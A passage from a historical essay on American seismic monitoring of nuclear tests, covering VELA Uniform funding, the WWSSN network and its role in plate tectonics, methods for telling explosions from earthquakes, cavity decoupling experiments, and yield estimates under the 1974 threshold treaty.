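The Large Aperture Seismic Array (LASA) in Montana took the same principle much further. Archambeau credited the idea to Robert Frosch, who took it from underwater acoustics, where such arrays had already worked. Adding the traces together helps only if the wave has much the same shape at every instrument. Sea water is fairly uniform, but the Earth's crust varies from place to place, so a wave can arrive with different shapes at opposite ends of a wide array. Romney objected to LASA, and Frosch replied that nobody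 had tried it. Archambeau thought Romney was right, but that he objected because he had a rival programme to protect. Archambeau considered the array far too large and thought Soviet scientists did better with a small one on uniform rock. But he conceded that LASA eventually worked and that its signal processing became a powerful tool.

Time's *Seismology* presented a nearly finished American listening post, apparently LASA, as a new element in the renewed Geneva talks. The array therefore had diplomatic value, whatever specialists thought of its cost. In 1968, Norway and the United States agreed to build a second large array, NORSAR, on Norwegian soil. The National Research Council counts both arrays among the main expenses before 1970.

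Seismologists could know an explosion's time, place and size in advance, unlike an earthquake's. By 1960, VELA's planners had detailed proposals for small chemical and nuclear explosions. The Soviet government objected that the United States might use the nuclear explosions to develop weapons, and the Defense Department did plan to study weapons effects alongside the seismic experiments. The chemical explosions went ahead, but the United States postponed the nuclear ones because the governments could not agree on safeguards. It carried out seven underground nuclear tests for VELA Uniform between 1963 and 1971, including a pair to test whether a cavity muffles an explosion.

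### How the money produced experts

Before VELA, seismology depended mainly on what the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* calls "a handful of dedicated workers", most of whom had very little money. The geologist Robert Wallace recalled in *Earthquakes, Minerals and Me* (1996) that some people called the field a cottage industry. The United States needed to have more seismologists before it could learn much more from their work.

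For students, the change meant wages. Archambeau entered Caltech in 1959 in one of its largest geophysics classes. Defense contracts paid most of the class as research associates, and he thought few of them could have afforded Caltech otherwise. Bryan Isacks began his doctorate the same year at Lamont, Columbia University's geological observatory, in a seismology group of about ten people, including students. According to Barth's *Interview of Bryan Isacks* (1998), he effectively received a regular salary while he took his courses. An older student told him it was a good time to enter the field because it had more money than students. Lamont also built a new seismology building.

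The number of students took longer to rise. Isacks remembered few newcomers in the early 1960s, which he attributed partly to the low birth rate during the Depression, and a larger group only five or six years after he started. Hough counts six doctorates from Caltech's seismological laboratory between 1950 and 1960 and 22 between 1960 and 1970. Four of the 22 came in 1961, too early for VELA to have recruited the students, since a doctorate took four or five years. Hough connects these four with the International Geophysical Year, which had already raised interest in the subject. VELA then sustained the increase in students.

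Published work grew faster. In the 1950s a typical annual volume of the *Bulletin of the Seismological Society of America* held 60 to 70 papers on about 400 pages. The 1963 volume ran to 1,460 pages, many of them on the great Chilean earthquake of 1960, and by 1970 the journal published more than 300 papers a year on over 2,000 pages. These counts cover one laboratory and one journal, so they are better evidence that the profession grew than of its size.

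Graduates then took the subject to other institutions. Stewart Smith, whom Archambeau named among his fellow students, finished his PhD in 1961, joined the Caltech faculty and later moved to the University of Washington, according to the Caltech Heritage Project's *Stewart Smith (PhD '61), Seismologist*. Almost all the Caltech graduates of the period had successful research careers at universities or in the US Geological Survey. Archambeau recalled that Caltech, Lamont and Berkeley were the leading centres at first, and that Pennsylvania State University and Princeton joined them later. Seismologists at Saint Louis University also worked on VELA, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Carl Kisslinger* (1998).

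Before VELA, the Geological Survey had played little part in monitoring earthquakes. VELA paid a group at its Denver office, under Lou Pakiser, to study the Earth's crust, because analysts could not interpret waves from Soviet explosions without knowing what rock the waves had crossed. As VELA money declined, the group turned to earthquakes. After the Alaskan earthquake of 1964, it moved to Menlo Park, California, and became the core of a national earthquake research centre. Wallace stressed that the group itself proposed the move.

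Seismologists also became early users of computers. Caltech acquired a large IBM machine in 1959, and Archambeau recalled that he and another geophysics student were its first users, ahead of the physicists. At Lamont, Bruce Bolt and James Dorman wrote one of the earliest programs for locating earthquakes. It started from a trial position and depth, calculated when waves from there should have reached each station, and adjusted the trial position to minimize the squared differences between the calculated and recorded times. Isacks estimated that it was accurate to about 10 km. Locating events was one of VELA's aims, but Isacks did not know whether VELA had paid for Lamont's computer.

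Private companies offered jobs too. United Electrodynamics, which Teledyne later absorbed, held the contract to run VELA's data centre in Alexandria, Virginia. It lent Archambeau money to finish his studies on condition that he work there afterwards. At the centre he worked on signal processing and on how waves travel through the Earth, then left for a tenured post at Caltech.

Advising the government was another career path. Berkner chaired the panel that planned VELA's seismological research. Jack Oliver, who led Lamont's seismologists, took part in the test-ban negotiations. Lynn Sykes, another Lamont student of the early 1960s, began by studying natural earthquakes and gradually moved into test detection. He told the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, in *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, that he later testified at at least five congressional hearings, most of them in the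 1980s.

Few of the students seem to have joined to help bring about a treaty. Isacks could not remember any major discussion at Lamont of how best to detect bombs. He and his colleagues wanted to learn about the Earth's interior, and the test ban had provided the money. Archambeau, by contrast, strongly favored a ban and thought most of his Caltech colleagues also favored one, though less firmly. VELA had created a technical community, but it lacked the shared policy aim that Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires.

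### What military money did to the discipline

Historians have disagreed about whether military funding distorted the sciences that took it. Some hold that the military "shaped the questions" that researchers asked and valued. Barth reached a different conclusion after examining VELA's record in *The politics of seismology*. According to Hough, he argued that the money greatly sped up research and increased its output, but he could not attribute any major change in the direction of seismology to the military's interests. He also argued that seismologists saw that arms control gave them a chance to modernise their field, helped decide how to do it, and did not "lose control of their discipline".

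Much of the evidence supports him. Papers on military subjects remained a small minority in the *Bulletin* throughout the 1960s. Isacks described the Air Force grants at Lamont as so broad that scientists could define the research more or less as they liked. Seismologists could also find other sponsors. Oliver chose to study deep earthquakes, a neglected subject, because they lay outside VELA's work. He obtained about $100,000 from the National Science Foundation, and Isacks spent a year in Fiji recording the earthquakes.

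VELA's research goals were also unusually easy for academic seismologists to meet. To judge a distant explosion, the military needed to know how earthquakes begin, what the crust is made of and how waves cross the mantle, and academic seismologists wanted to answer the same questions. Archambeau remarked that it was hard to do seismology that was not relevant. Hough finds a clearer case of military support distorting research in the Antarctic work of the International Geophysical Year, which relied on military transport and bases. Seismologists there measured ice shelves that they would otherwise have ignored, and the resulting papers were of no great geophysical importance.

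Researchers who could choose their own subjects were not always independent in public debate. James Brune, then a young seismologist, objected to government contracts because he believed officials were misusing the research and did not want to solve the detection problem. Archambeau thought Brune was partly right but saw no conspiracy. He complained that AFTAC was slow to use new results and had discouraged him from a line of work he thought promising. When he joined a research programme with Soviet scientists in the 1980s, some former friends criticised him, mainly, he believed, because they were afraid of losing their contracts.

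He also sat for four or five years on a panel that reviewed AFTAC's work. By his account, he lost the seat after he wrote a critical report on how AFTAC and the CIA had handled alleged Soviet breaches of the 150 kt limit. This is his side of a quarrel, and AFTAC might tell it differently. Still, his testimony bears on whether scientists felt free to contradict the agency that paid them, which a count of journal papers cannot settle. Barth's interviews and Hough's article also draw heavily on people whose careers VELA launched and who had good reason to remember it kindly.

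It is harder to say how much of the progress in detection came from VELA's spending. Jack Ruina, a former director of ARPA, told Barth that one seismologist, Jack Evernden, had contributed more than the rest of the multimillion-dollar programme. Archambeau, who admired Evernden, thought this claim silly because Evernden had built on groundwork that VELA had paid for.

### The budget after 1970

According to the National Research Council, ARPA's annual budget for seismic research and array development, excluding AFTAC's operations, was $31 million in 1970, $19 million in 1972, $10 million in 1974 and $8 million in 1979. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. American prices nearly doubled over the decade, so the budget fell by about six-sevenths after inflation.

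The cuts probably hurt universities less than the total budget suggests. Universities received about $6 million a year from ARPA until 1983, and if that amount stayed constant, their share of the budget rose from a fifth in 1970 to three-quarters in 1979. The cuts would then have fallen mainly on arrays and other hardware. Seismologists also had other sources of funding by then. National Science Foundation support grew after the Alaskan earthquake, and under President Nixon the Geological Survey's earthquake programme grew from about $1 million to about $7 million a year. Wallace thought the Survey's increase was partly a fluke, caused by a congressional aide's excitement about the idea of controlling earthquakes.

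ARPA's budget recovered to $18 million in 1982 and stayed between $14 million and $18 million through 1987. From 1983, however, a growing part of it went to new arrays and to the Center for Seismic Studies, a computer facility that became the prototype for the test-ban treaty's international data centre. University research shrank as ARPA concentrated on building systems. In 1990 Congress took money from ARPA to create a separate university programme under the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The new programme ran from 1991 to 1996 and awarded 57 grants or contracts, worth $3.3 million a year in its later years. It had budget difficulties every year, and many leading seismologists chose not to apply.

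Jih (2024) writes in *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban Treaties* that the Defense Department handed applied seismological research to the Department of Energy in 1994, on the understanding that Energy would continue to support universities and companies. Energy spent $3.7 million on outside research in fiscal 1995 and $4.4 million in 1996, then almost stopped. The main fund for university and contractor research fell from about $12 million a year to $8.8 million in fiscal 1997, the first budget year after the CTBT opened for signature, although researchers now also had to study sound waves in the sea and air and traces of radioactive material. The State Department ran a much smaller programme. Jih, a seismologist there, reported that its seismic research peaked between 2018 and 2021 and that the department was looking for a sustainable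 way to continue.

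## The worldwide seismograph network and its scientific results

In 1961 the Coast and Geodetic Survey began installing the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN) with VELA Uniform money. After the Second World War, most of the world's observatories still lacked properly calibrated instruments. When records from two stations differed, seismologists often could not tell whether the ground or the equipment had caused the difference. This uncertainty had contributed to the American-Soviet dispute over magnitudes in 1959.

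### Identical stations and open records

The National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, part of a 1977 report by a National Research Council panel, describes the network's design. An earlier Council committee had guided the design and chosen proven instruments that needed little further development. Each station had three seismometers for fast vibrations and three for slow ones. This split suppressed background vibrations with periods of about 3 to 9 seconds, which would otherwise have swamped the records. In each set of three, one seismometer recorded vertical motion and the other two recorded horizontal motion at right angles to each other.

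Operators at noisy sites could reduce the magnification of the fast instruments from 400,000 to as little as 3,125, halving it at each step, with little effect on the instruments' response to different frequencies. A calibration pulse at the start and end of each record let any reader work out how much ground motion a wiggle represented. A crystal clock accurate to one part in ten million drifted by no more than about a hundredth of a second a day, and a radio time signal marked the record every 12 hours. P-waves travel at about 8 km a second just below the crust, so a one-second clock error can shift an earthquake's calculated position by several kilometres.

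The stations sent their records to a centre in Washington, which later moved to North Carolina and then to Colorado. The centre photographed the records and sold copies to researchers, apparently below cost, since in 1977 the National Academies panel was still looking for ways to make it "more nearly self-supporting". The panel counted the time this saved among the network's greatest contributions. A student could study an earthquake from the records of a hundred stations without owning a seismometer.

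The original network had 123 stations, most of them at institutions with an interest in seismology. *A decade of international cooperation brings a standard seismic point of view* (1971) gives 115 stations in 61 countries and territories, including one in an Italian castle and one in an Icelandic police station. The US Geological Survey took over the network in the early 1970s, and its *Preserving Historic Earthquake Records and Photos of the Instruments that Recorded Them* gives a total of 135 stations over the network's whole life, from 1961 to 1996. According to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* (2019), the stations covered most of the non-communist world. The network therefore had a gap where VELA's sponsors most wanted information, and seismologists had to study Soviet explosions from outside the Soviet Union.

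### How Sykes tested transform faults

A chain of underwater mountains, the mid-ocean ridge, runs through all the major oceans. Around 1960 Harry Hess of Princeton proposed that new sea floor forms at its crest and spreads away on both sides. Long fractures cut across the ridge, and at each one the crest is offset, in places by hundreds of kilometres. Many geologists thought that faults had cut a continuous ridge and carried the pieces apart. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson suggested instead that the pieces had formed where they now lie. He called the fault joining two such pieces a transform fault, and argued that it slips because sea floor is spreading from both of them.

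The two explanations predict opposite movements. In the equatorial Atlantic the ridge runs roughly north to south, the fractures run east to west, and the crest usually lies farther east on the southern side of each fracture. If a fault had cut and shifted a single ridge, the southern side would have moved east. If Wilson was right, the southern side moves west between the two crests, because the sea floor there lies west of its own crest and spreads away from it. The sea floor across the fracture lies east of its crest and moves east. Wilson's explanation also implies that earthquakes should occur almost only between the two crests, because beyond them the sea floor on both sides of the fracture moves in the same direction. A simple offset should cause earthquakes along the whole fracture.

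Sykes (1967), in *Mechanism of Earthquakes and Nature of Faulting on the Mid-Oceanic Ridges*, tested these predictions with first motions, the evidence the Geneva experts had wanted to use to identify explosions. An earthquake sends out pushes in two opposite quadrants around the fault and pulls in the other two. For each station, Sykes noted whether the ground first moved up (a push) or down (a pull) and calculated the direction in which that wave had left the earthquake. He plotted the pushes and pulls on a diagram of a small imaginary sphere around the source, then looked for two planes, roughly at right angles, that separated them, since one of these planes had to be the fault.

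First motions from an earthquake on 15 November 1965 in the Romanche fracture zone fit two possible faults equally well. Either the southern side had moved west along a fault running almost east to west, or the eastern side had moved north along a fault running almost north to south. Sykes chose the east-west fault because the earthquake lay in a trench running within about 7 degrees of that fault's direction, and because earthquakes lined up along the fracture zones. A north-south fault would also have meant that the sea floor was sliding along the ridge, whereas earthquakes on the crest away from fractures showed the crust pulling apart.

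Sykes studied 17 earthquakes from 1962 to 1966. Ten lay on fracture zones, and all ten had moved as Wilson predicted. For one of these, a small earthquake in the remote South Pacific, he had to assume that the fault followed the fracture and could work out only the direction of slip. If each direction had been equally likely, all ten would have agreed with Wilson by chance about once in a thousand times. The ridge steps the opposite way near 35°N in the Atlantic, and the first motions there were reversed too. William Stauder and G. A. Bollinger had already published several solutions that fitted Wilson's idea, but all of them came from places where the ridge steps in one direction, so they could not fully test it. Stauder and Bollinger had also apparently not noticed that those earthquakes lay on fracture zones.

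Fewer than 1 percent of Sykes's readings conflicted with his solutions, compared with 15 to 20 percent in many earlier studies. The new instruments do not account for all the improvement. Stauder and Bollinger had also used WWSSN records, and for seven of the same earthquakes between 5 and 30 percent of their readings conflicted. Sykes read every record himself and relied mainly on the slow instruments, which often showed the first movement more clearly. He also used about 45 stations from the Canadian network and from institutions that worked with Lamont. VELA Uniform partly funded his study.

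Sykes and his colleagues also found four stations whose first motions regularly disagreed with those of nearby stations. The data centre confirmed that three of them had reversed polarity, and technicians corrected them on maintenance visits. In 1958, Western experts had feared that a government might create this fault on purpose. These reversals were presumably accidental, but researchers studying the ocean floor caught them because they could compare many similar stations.

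After the study, first motion was still not a workable way to monitor small explosions. Sykes could get reliable solutions for earthquakes down to about magnitude 6, but in 1960 the United States had proposed a treaty threshold of magnitude 4.75. Waves at that threshold are about 18 times smaller than at magnitude 6.

### Earthquake maps and the 1968 synthesis

According to the National Academies panel, the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located and the precision of those locations increased three- to fivefold during the 1960s. Sykes found that earthquakes on parts of the ridge fell within belts less than 20 km wide. Worldwide, such belts surround large areas that have very few earthquakes and that geologists now call plates.

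The Swedish seismologist Dahlman (1971) pointed out that networks with stations in different places would produce different maps of this kind, and that Scandinavian and Canadian stations had located about 250 events in 1970 that were missing from the American agency's reports. The choice of network probably mattered less for mapping the belts, which large earthquakes also outline, than for detecting the small events that concerned test monitors.

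Isacks, Oliver and Sykes brought the evidence together in *Seismology and the New Global Tectonics* (1968). They compared the first motions of about a hundred earthquakes with a model by Xavier Le Pichon, a French geophysicist then at Lamont, who had divided the Earth's surface into six rigid blocks. Le Pichon had calculated how the blocks move mainly from magnetic and topographic data gathered where they separate, then predicted how they should move where they collide. The earthquakes there mostly matched his predictions. This was a real test because the magnetic data contained no direct information about movements in the collision zones. The match between the blocks' edges and the earthquake belts was weaker evidence because, as the three seismologists acknowledged, Le Pichon had partly used the belts to choose the blocks.

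Isacks, Oliver, and Sykes wrote that their paper was not impartial and that they had looked for seismological evidence against plate tectonics without finding any serious obstacle. Charles Richter, co-author of the Gutenberg-Richter law, was more cautious. In *Comments on paper by B. Isacks, J. Oliver, and L. R. Sykes* (1969), he called the synthesis a valuable service but thought it left significant questions about Japan and the Alpide belt, the mountain chain that runs from the Alps into Asia.

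### How much the network explains

Geologists would probably have accepted plate tectonics without the WWSSN. In *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics*, Le Pichon (2013) recalled that the decisive test came from magnetism. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field has reversed many times, so if the sea floor spreads from a ridge, the rocks on either side should carry matching stripes of normal and reversed magnetism. In his thesis, written in late 1965, Le Pichon had rejected sea-floor spreading, partly because too little heat seemed to escape from the ridges. In May 1966 a colleague showed him a 1,000 km magnetic profile from the South Pacific that was almost perfectly symmetrical about the ridge, and he told his wife that Hess was right. At a New York conference that November, the chairman could not find anyone willing to defend the old view, and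 Sykes published his paper five months later.

Le Pichon may have given magnetism extra weight because he worked on it. Similarly, the 1977 panel that credited the network with a key role was asking for money to maintain it. But Le Pichon also credited the seismologists. He recalled that Sykes had completed Wilson's test before the conference, and that scientists accepted sea-floor spreading because it had passed both that test and the magnetic one.

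Some of the seismological evidence also came from outside the WWSSN. Oliver and Isacks used their own recordings from Fiji and Tonga to discover that slabs of sea floor sink beneath the island arcs. They found that waves travelling through the zone of deep earthquakes differed sharply from waves travelling through the surrounding mantle. They drew the now familiar picture of a descending slab only after comparing these results with records of West Indian earthquakes.

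The WWSSN's main contribution was evidence of how the plates are moving now. Magnetic stripes record spreading over millions of years, but not the direction of slip on a fault today. With WWSSN records, seismologists could determine that direction on nearly every plate boundary within a few years, long before satellites measured plate movements directly in the 1980s.

### What the science did for the verification community

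Plate tectonics gave talented people a reason to work with seismic data whether or not they cared about arms control. Le Pichon recalled that most of the people who developed and tested the theory were about thirty or younger. Sykes studied earthquakes before he worked on test monitoring. If VELA had paid only for bomb detection, it might never have attracted him, and he would have had less reason to stay in seismology when interest in a test ban faded.

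The scientific value also gave other countries a reason to take part. By 1967 VELA had spent about $9 million on the WWSSN, and foreign scientific organisations had contributed perhaps more than $6.5 million. These organisations probably would not have spent so much on a network that served only the American military. The National Academies panel reported that the network had stimulated research at institutions that previously had no modern equipment.

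Some of the science was directly useful for monitoring nuclear tests. Isacks and colleagues noted that waves from the Longshot nuclear explosion had travelled at different speeds in different directions, because cold, dense slabs beneath island arcs carry waves faster than the surrounding mantle. Analysts who ignore the slabs will miscalculate the locations of earthquakes and explosions.

The argument that plate tectonics kept seismologists in the field is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from individual careers. Nobody has counted how many would have left without it. The argument also depends on the fact that earthquake researchers and test monitors needed much the same records. If a verification problem has little scientific interest of its own, a sponsor cannot expect the science to keep researchers working on it.

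### Neglect and succession

The WWSSN lost funding despite its scientific success. In 1967 it cost less than $1 million a year to run, including an annual visit to each station. VELA then began to withdraw its support, and no other agency took full responsibility. The National Science Foundation provided $283,500 a year, and the agency running the network cut back on maintenance. By 1977, three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a technician's visit, and the quality of the records was beginning to decline.

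The Geological Survey requested money for the network in its fiscal 1976 budget, but the Interior Department removed the request. The next year the department supported it, but the White House budget office removed it. The panel complained in its report that no stable federal program existed for such support, and asked for at least $860,000 a year, less than five days of VELA Uniform's spending at its 1961 rate. The National Academies' *Support for the Improved Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, a later chapter of the report, estimates that at least 14 federal agencies depended on seismological information. The panel proposed that the agencies using the data jointly oversee the network. It also proposed a larger plan, costing $1.89 million a year to run, that would add newer digital stations.

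Other researchers soon built new networks. In the 1970s physicists wanted to know whether gravitational waves could make the whole Earth vibrate, which led to Project IDA, a set of digital stations that recorded very slow motions. In 1983 American universities formed a consortium called IRIS, which launched the Global Seismographic Network (GSN) in 1988. Ringler, Anthony and colleagues (2022) count 180 stations across the GSN and its French counterpart, GEOSCOPE, in *Achievements and prospects of global broadband seismographic networks*.

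The Seismological Society of America's *Global Seismology* (2025) reports that the GSN has about 150 stations, which the National Science Foundation and the Geological Survey support jointly. Some are in Mongolia and western China, where political divisions had limited the older network. The GSN provides free real-time data to anyone, and some of its stations also serve the CTBT's monitoring system.

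The WWSSN's records from 1962 to 1978 survive on about 3.7 million pieces of film, which are slowly degrading. In July 2025 the U.S. Geological Survey released scans of about 5 percent of them in *World-Wide Standardized Seismographic Network Film Chip Scans*. The scans cover 153 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more and 156 nuclear explosions.

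## Telling explosions from earthquakes and measuring their size, 1963 to 1990

First motion had proved too unreliable for identifying small explosions, so in the early 1960s seismologists turned to the waves that arrive after the first P-wave. Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who had specialised in quarry blasts, noticed that nuclear explosions often produced a strong P-wave but no visible S-wave, the slower wave that shakes rock from side to side. In an earthquake the S-wave is usually much stronger than the P-wave. According to Richards and Zavales, Leet's "lonesome P" test was unreliable too, because many records of explosions did contain S-waves. Seismologists succeeded by comparing P-waves with surface waves, which travel along the ground.

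### Weak surface waves

On 1 June 1963, six weeks before the Moscow talks opened, James Brune, Jack Oliver and a colleague published a comparison of 35 underground explosions with more than 100 earthquakes in California and Nevada. They matched events whose short waves through the crust were the same size. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any of the explosions.

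An explosion pushes outwards from a small volume of rock for a fraction of a second. An earthquake with P-waves of the same size may break several kilometres of fault over several seconds. The explosion therefore produces mostly short-period waves, while the earthquake also produces long-period ones. Seismologists measure P-waves at a period of about one second and surface waves at about 20 seconds, so the earthquake's surface waves look much larger than the explosion's.

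They express the comparison as two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from the P-wave, and surface-wave magnitude, Ms, comes from the surface waves:

mb = log(A/T) + C

Ms = log(A/T) + 1.66 log D + 3.3

In both formulas, A is the size of the ground motion and T is the wave's period in seconds. In the first, A is in nanometres and C corrects for distance. In the second, A is in micrometres and D is the distance from the event in degrees of arc. The method is called Ms:mb.

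In 1965 the United States exploded LONGSHOT, an 80 kt device, in the Aleutian Islands of Alaska. R. C. Liebermann and Paul Pomeroy found that its surface-wave magnitude (Ms) was only 3.9, whereas they would have expected about 6.1 from an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude (mb). At a station 60 degrees away, an Ms of 3.9 corresponds to a surface wave of about 0.09 micrometres, and an Ms of 6.1 to one of about 14 micrometres, nearly 160 times as large. An analyst would therefore classify a new event with LONGSHOT's mb as an explosion if its Ms were 4.0 and as an earthquake if its Ms were 5.9. Liebermann and Pomeroy used the same reasoning to identify two events in southern Algeria as French nuclear tests.

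The gap can be narrower. Among small events in Nevada, earthquakes had an Ms about 0.8 higher on average than explosions with the same mb, so their surface waves were just over six times larger. The two groups stayed separate down to below mb 4 and did not seem to be converging. The method also needs surface waves large enough to measure, and explosions make weak ones. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) points out that an explosion can also release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, which adds earthquake-like waves to the record.

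Seismologists needed Ms:mb for only a minority of events. Lynn Sykes, Jack Evernden and Inés Cifuentes showed in 1983 that 90 percent of events of mb 4.5 or more could be identified as earthquakes because they lay deeper than 30 km or more than 25 km out to sea. Ms:mb could classify the rest. The modern count is 7,500 earthquakes a year at magnitude 4 or more. Under the Gutenberg-Richter law with b = 1, about 2,400 of these reach magnitude 4.5, which leaves roughly 240 a year worldwide for Ms:mb.

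Richards and Zavales judged from these results that seismologists had met the American requirements of 1963 by the late 1960s. The evidence is strongest for the threshold of magnitude 4.75 that the United States proposed in 1960. WWSSN records were good enough for routine use of Ms:mb down to mb 4.5, although the network needed more stations to detect events in Eurasia. By 1963 the United States wanted to monitor down to about magnitude 4. For that level Richards and Zavales cite the Nevada comparison, which dates from 1971 and covers one region, so their date may be a few years early for the whole world.

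Evernden and Marsh likewise put the limit that American seismologists established between 1965 and 1970 at about mb 4.75, or 10 to 15 kt in Nevada's hard rock. They recall that representatives of the weapons laboratories dismissed the achievement, arguing that a designer could develop a full-size weapon without testing above 10 to 20 kt. In 1962, Paul Nitze had made much the same argument about smaller explosions.

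### Hiding an explosion in a cavity

Ms:mb identifies an explosion only if its waves are strong enough to record. In early 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, proposed a way to weaken them, called decoupling. A tamped explosion, one packed tightly into rock, crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it. If the device instead hangs in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less of the energy becomes seismic waves. The cavity volume needed is roughly proportional to the explosion's yield.

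Nobody knew how much a large underground cavity would muffle a nuclear explosion. Latter calculated that it could weaken the seismic waves by a factor of up to 300, while the Berkner panel thought about 10 more likely. Latter and Hans Bethe presented the idea at Geneva in late 1959. Bethe later recalled that the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". They eventually accepted the theory but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. Chemical explosions in salt in 1960, under the name Project COWBOY, supported the theory but gave a factor below 300. Carl Romney told Congress in 1963 that the factor might be 200.

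VELA Uniform tested decoupling in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. The 5.3 kt SALMON explosion of 22 October 1964, at a depth of 2,710 feet (about 830 metres), left a cavity, according to the Department of Energy's *Salmon, Mississippi, Site*. On 3 December 1966 the experimenters exploded STERLING, a 0.38 kt device, inside that cavity (*The Nuclear Testing Program*). They also fired about two tons of chemical explosive in a nearby drill hole for comparison, according to *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967). Seismologists generally estimate that the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, compared with a tamped explosion of the same yield in the same salt.

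A factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by about 1.85. With the published constants for the main Soviet site, a tamped 10 kt explosion has a magnitude of 5.2, so one decoupled as well as STERLING would have a magnitude of about 3.35. The WWSSN could not have identified an explosion that small. That magnitude is around the limit of what Richards and Zavales expect a good modern network to detect.

STERLING was less useful as a guide to how a government might cheat. Its cavity came from an explosion 14 times larger, and other countries would detect a government that made one the same way. Stations as far away as Japan and Sweden had recorded the 3 kt GNOME explosion in salt. Studies that accompanied COWBOY had concluded that engineers could instead dissolve a cavity in a salt dome with water, and VELA tried to build one. In 1962 its planners expected a cavity for a 100-ton explosion to take a year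 and cost $3.2 million. Richards and Zavales report that by 1965 VELA had spent more than that without starting construction, even though it did not have to keep the project secret.

The results also took a long time to interpret. The first analysis suggested that STERLING's waves began to weaken above about 10 Hz, a quarter of the value the simplest theory predicted. *Sterling revisited*, a study at Livermore, later found that the original analysts had not properly allowed for noise and that the experiment agreed almost perfectly with theory. The correction probably helps monitors, because a decoupled explosion keeps more of its strength at high frequencies, which nearby stations can record. The Soviet Union carried out its own pair of explosions in a salt dome at Azgir, in 1971 and 1976, according to *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt*.

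Decoupling explains much of the gap between the explosions seismologists could identify and those they would promise to catch. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1988 that networks could identify explosions below 1 kt if nobody tried to hide them, but experts did not agree that networks could catch a determined cheat until yields reached 10 kt.

### The 150 kt limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a 150 kt limit, which took effect in 1976. No government could hide an explosion anywhere near that size, but monitors now had to measure the yield to tell whether a test exceeded the limit.

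According to the article *The politics of verification*, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended a limit of 75 kt, and President Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the proposal because the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150 kt. The choice was not based on seismology, since stations outside the Soviet Union could readily have monitored any of these limits, but 150 kt interfered least with American weapons development.

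American analysts estimated Soviet yields from mb, using a formula fitted mainly to explosions in Nevada. With the constants that seismologists later published for the two countries' test sites, a 150 kt explosion has a magnitude of

3.92 + 0.81 log 150 = 5.68 in Nevada

4.45 + 0.75 log 150 = 6.08 at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan

An analyst who put the Soviet magnitude of 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get

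log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67

which is a yield of about 470 kt, three times the legal limit. The table gives the same calculation for other lawful tests in Kazakhstan. In the last column the analyst first subtracts 0.2 from the magnitude, the correction that the US government adopted in 1977.

| True yield | Magnitude in Kazakhstan | Yield from the Nevada formula | Yield after subtracting 0.2 |
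|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kt | 5.72 | About 170 kt | About 95 kt |
| 100 kt | 5.95 | About 320 kt | About 180 kt |
| 150 kt | 6.08 | About 470 kt | About 265 kt |

A Soviet test at a third of the limit would have looked like a violation without a correction, and one at two-thirds of the limit would have looked like a violation even with the official correction.

The difference in magnitude, which seismologists call the bias, comes from the upper mantle below the test sites. The mantle is hotter under Nevada than under Kazakhstan, so it absorbs more of the P-waves before they reach distant stations.

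Early evidence suggested that the formula for estimating yields in Nevada could give figures that were too high elsewhere. In 1960 Soviet scientists reported that 660 tons of TNT exploded in Kirgizia had made seismic waves as strong as 5 kt would under the conditions of RAINIER, the first contained American test. Latter rejected the claim because the Soviet scientists had given no confirming details, but Richards and Zavales think it was about right. LONGSHOT gave much better evidence because Americans knew its yield was 80 kt, and the Nevada formula gave 300 kt.

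### Measuring the bias

Surface waves offered a way to check. Waves with a period of 20 seconds lose little strength in hot mantle, so one formula should work for hard rock everywhere. Evernden and Marsh give it as

log Y = 0.762 Ms − 1

This formula gives about 94 kt for LONGSHOT's Ms of 3.9, much closer to the true 80 kt than the P-wave estimate was. That is not an independent test if LONGSHOT was among the explosions used to fit the formula. Evernden and Marsh then applied the formula to 33 Soviet explosions whose magnitudes Sykes and Cifuentes had carefully measured. The yields from the uncorrected P-waves were three to four times those from the surface waves. Subtracting about 0.35 from mb for the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya, and 0.45 for the Kazakhstan site, made the two sets of yields agree.

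Another check used travel times. Hot rock both slows and weakens P-waves, so late arrivals at a place indicate weak waves there. Soviet seismological bulletins had published arrival times from a station at Semipalatinsk, near the Kazakh test site, for decades. Evernden used them to calculate a bias of 0.45, with an uncertainty of 0.02. A method based on the frequencies in the P-wave gave 0.35, but its assumptions about the explosion could have put it off by 0.1. The constants published since then imply a bias of 0.40 for a 150 kt explosion, midway between the two estimates.

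American intelligence provided a check that did not depend on seismology. It estimated that warheads on new Soviet missiles in the mid-1970s had yields of 300 to 600 kt. Seismic estimates using the official correction put five large tests on Novaya Zemlya before 1976 at 600 to 800 kt, a range for which the Soviet Union had no known warhead. A bias of 0.35 to 0.40 lowered the estimates to 300 to 500 kt. The argument assumes that Soviet designers tested these warheads at full yield, but it supports the same conclusion as the others.

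Some Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the 150 kt limit in the corrected estimates. Even with a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh got an average of about 175 kt for the five largest tests in Kazakhstan after 1978, with a range of 155 to 195 kt. They suspected that the cause was some property of the rock or a slight error in the formula. The Office of Technology Assessment found that all the estimates for Soviet tests fell within the scatter that measurement error would produce if no test had exceeded 150 kt. The evidence was therefore consistent with compliance, but seismologists could not prove that no test had reached 160 kt.

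### The long life of a wrong correction

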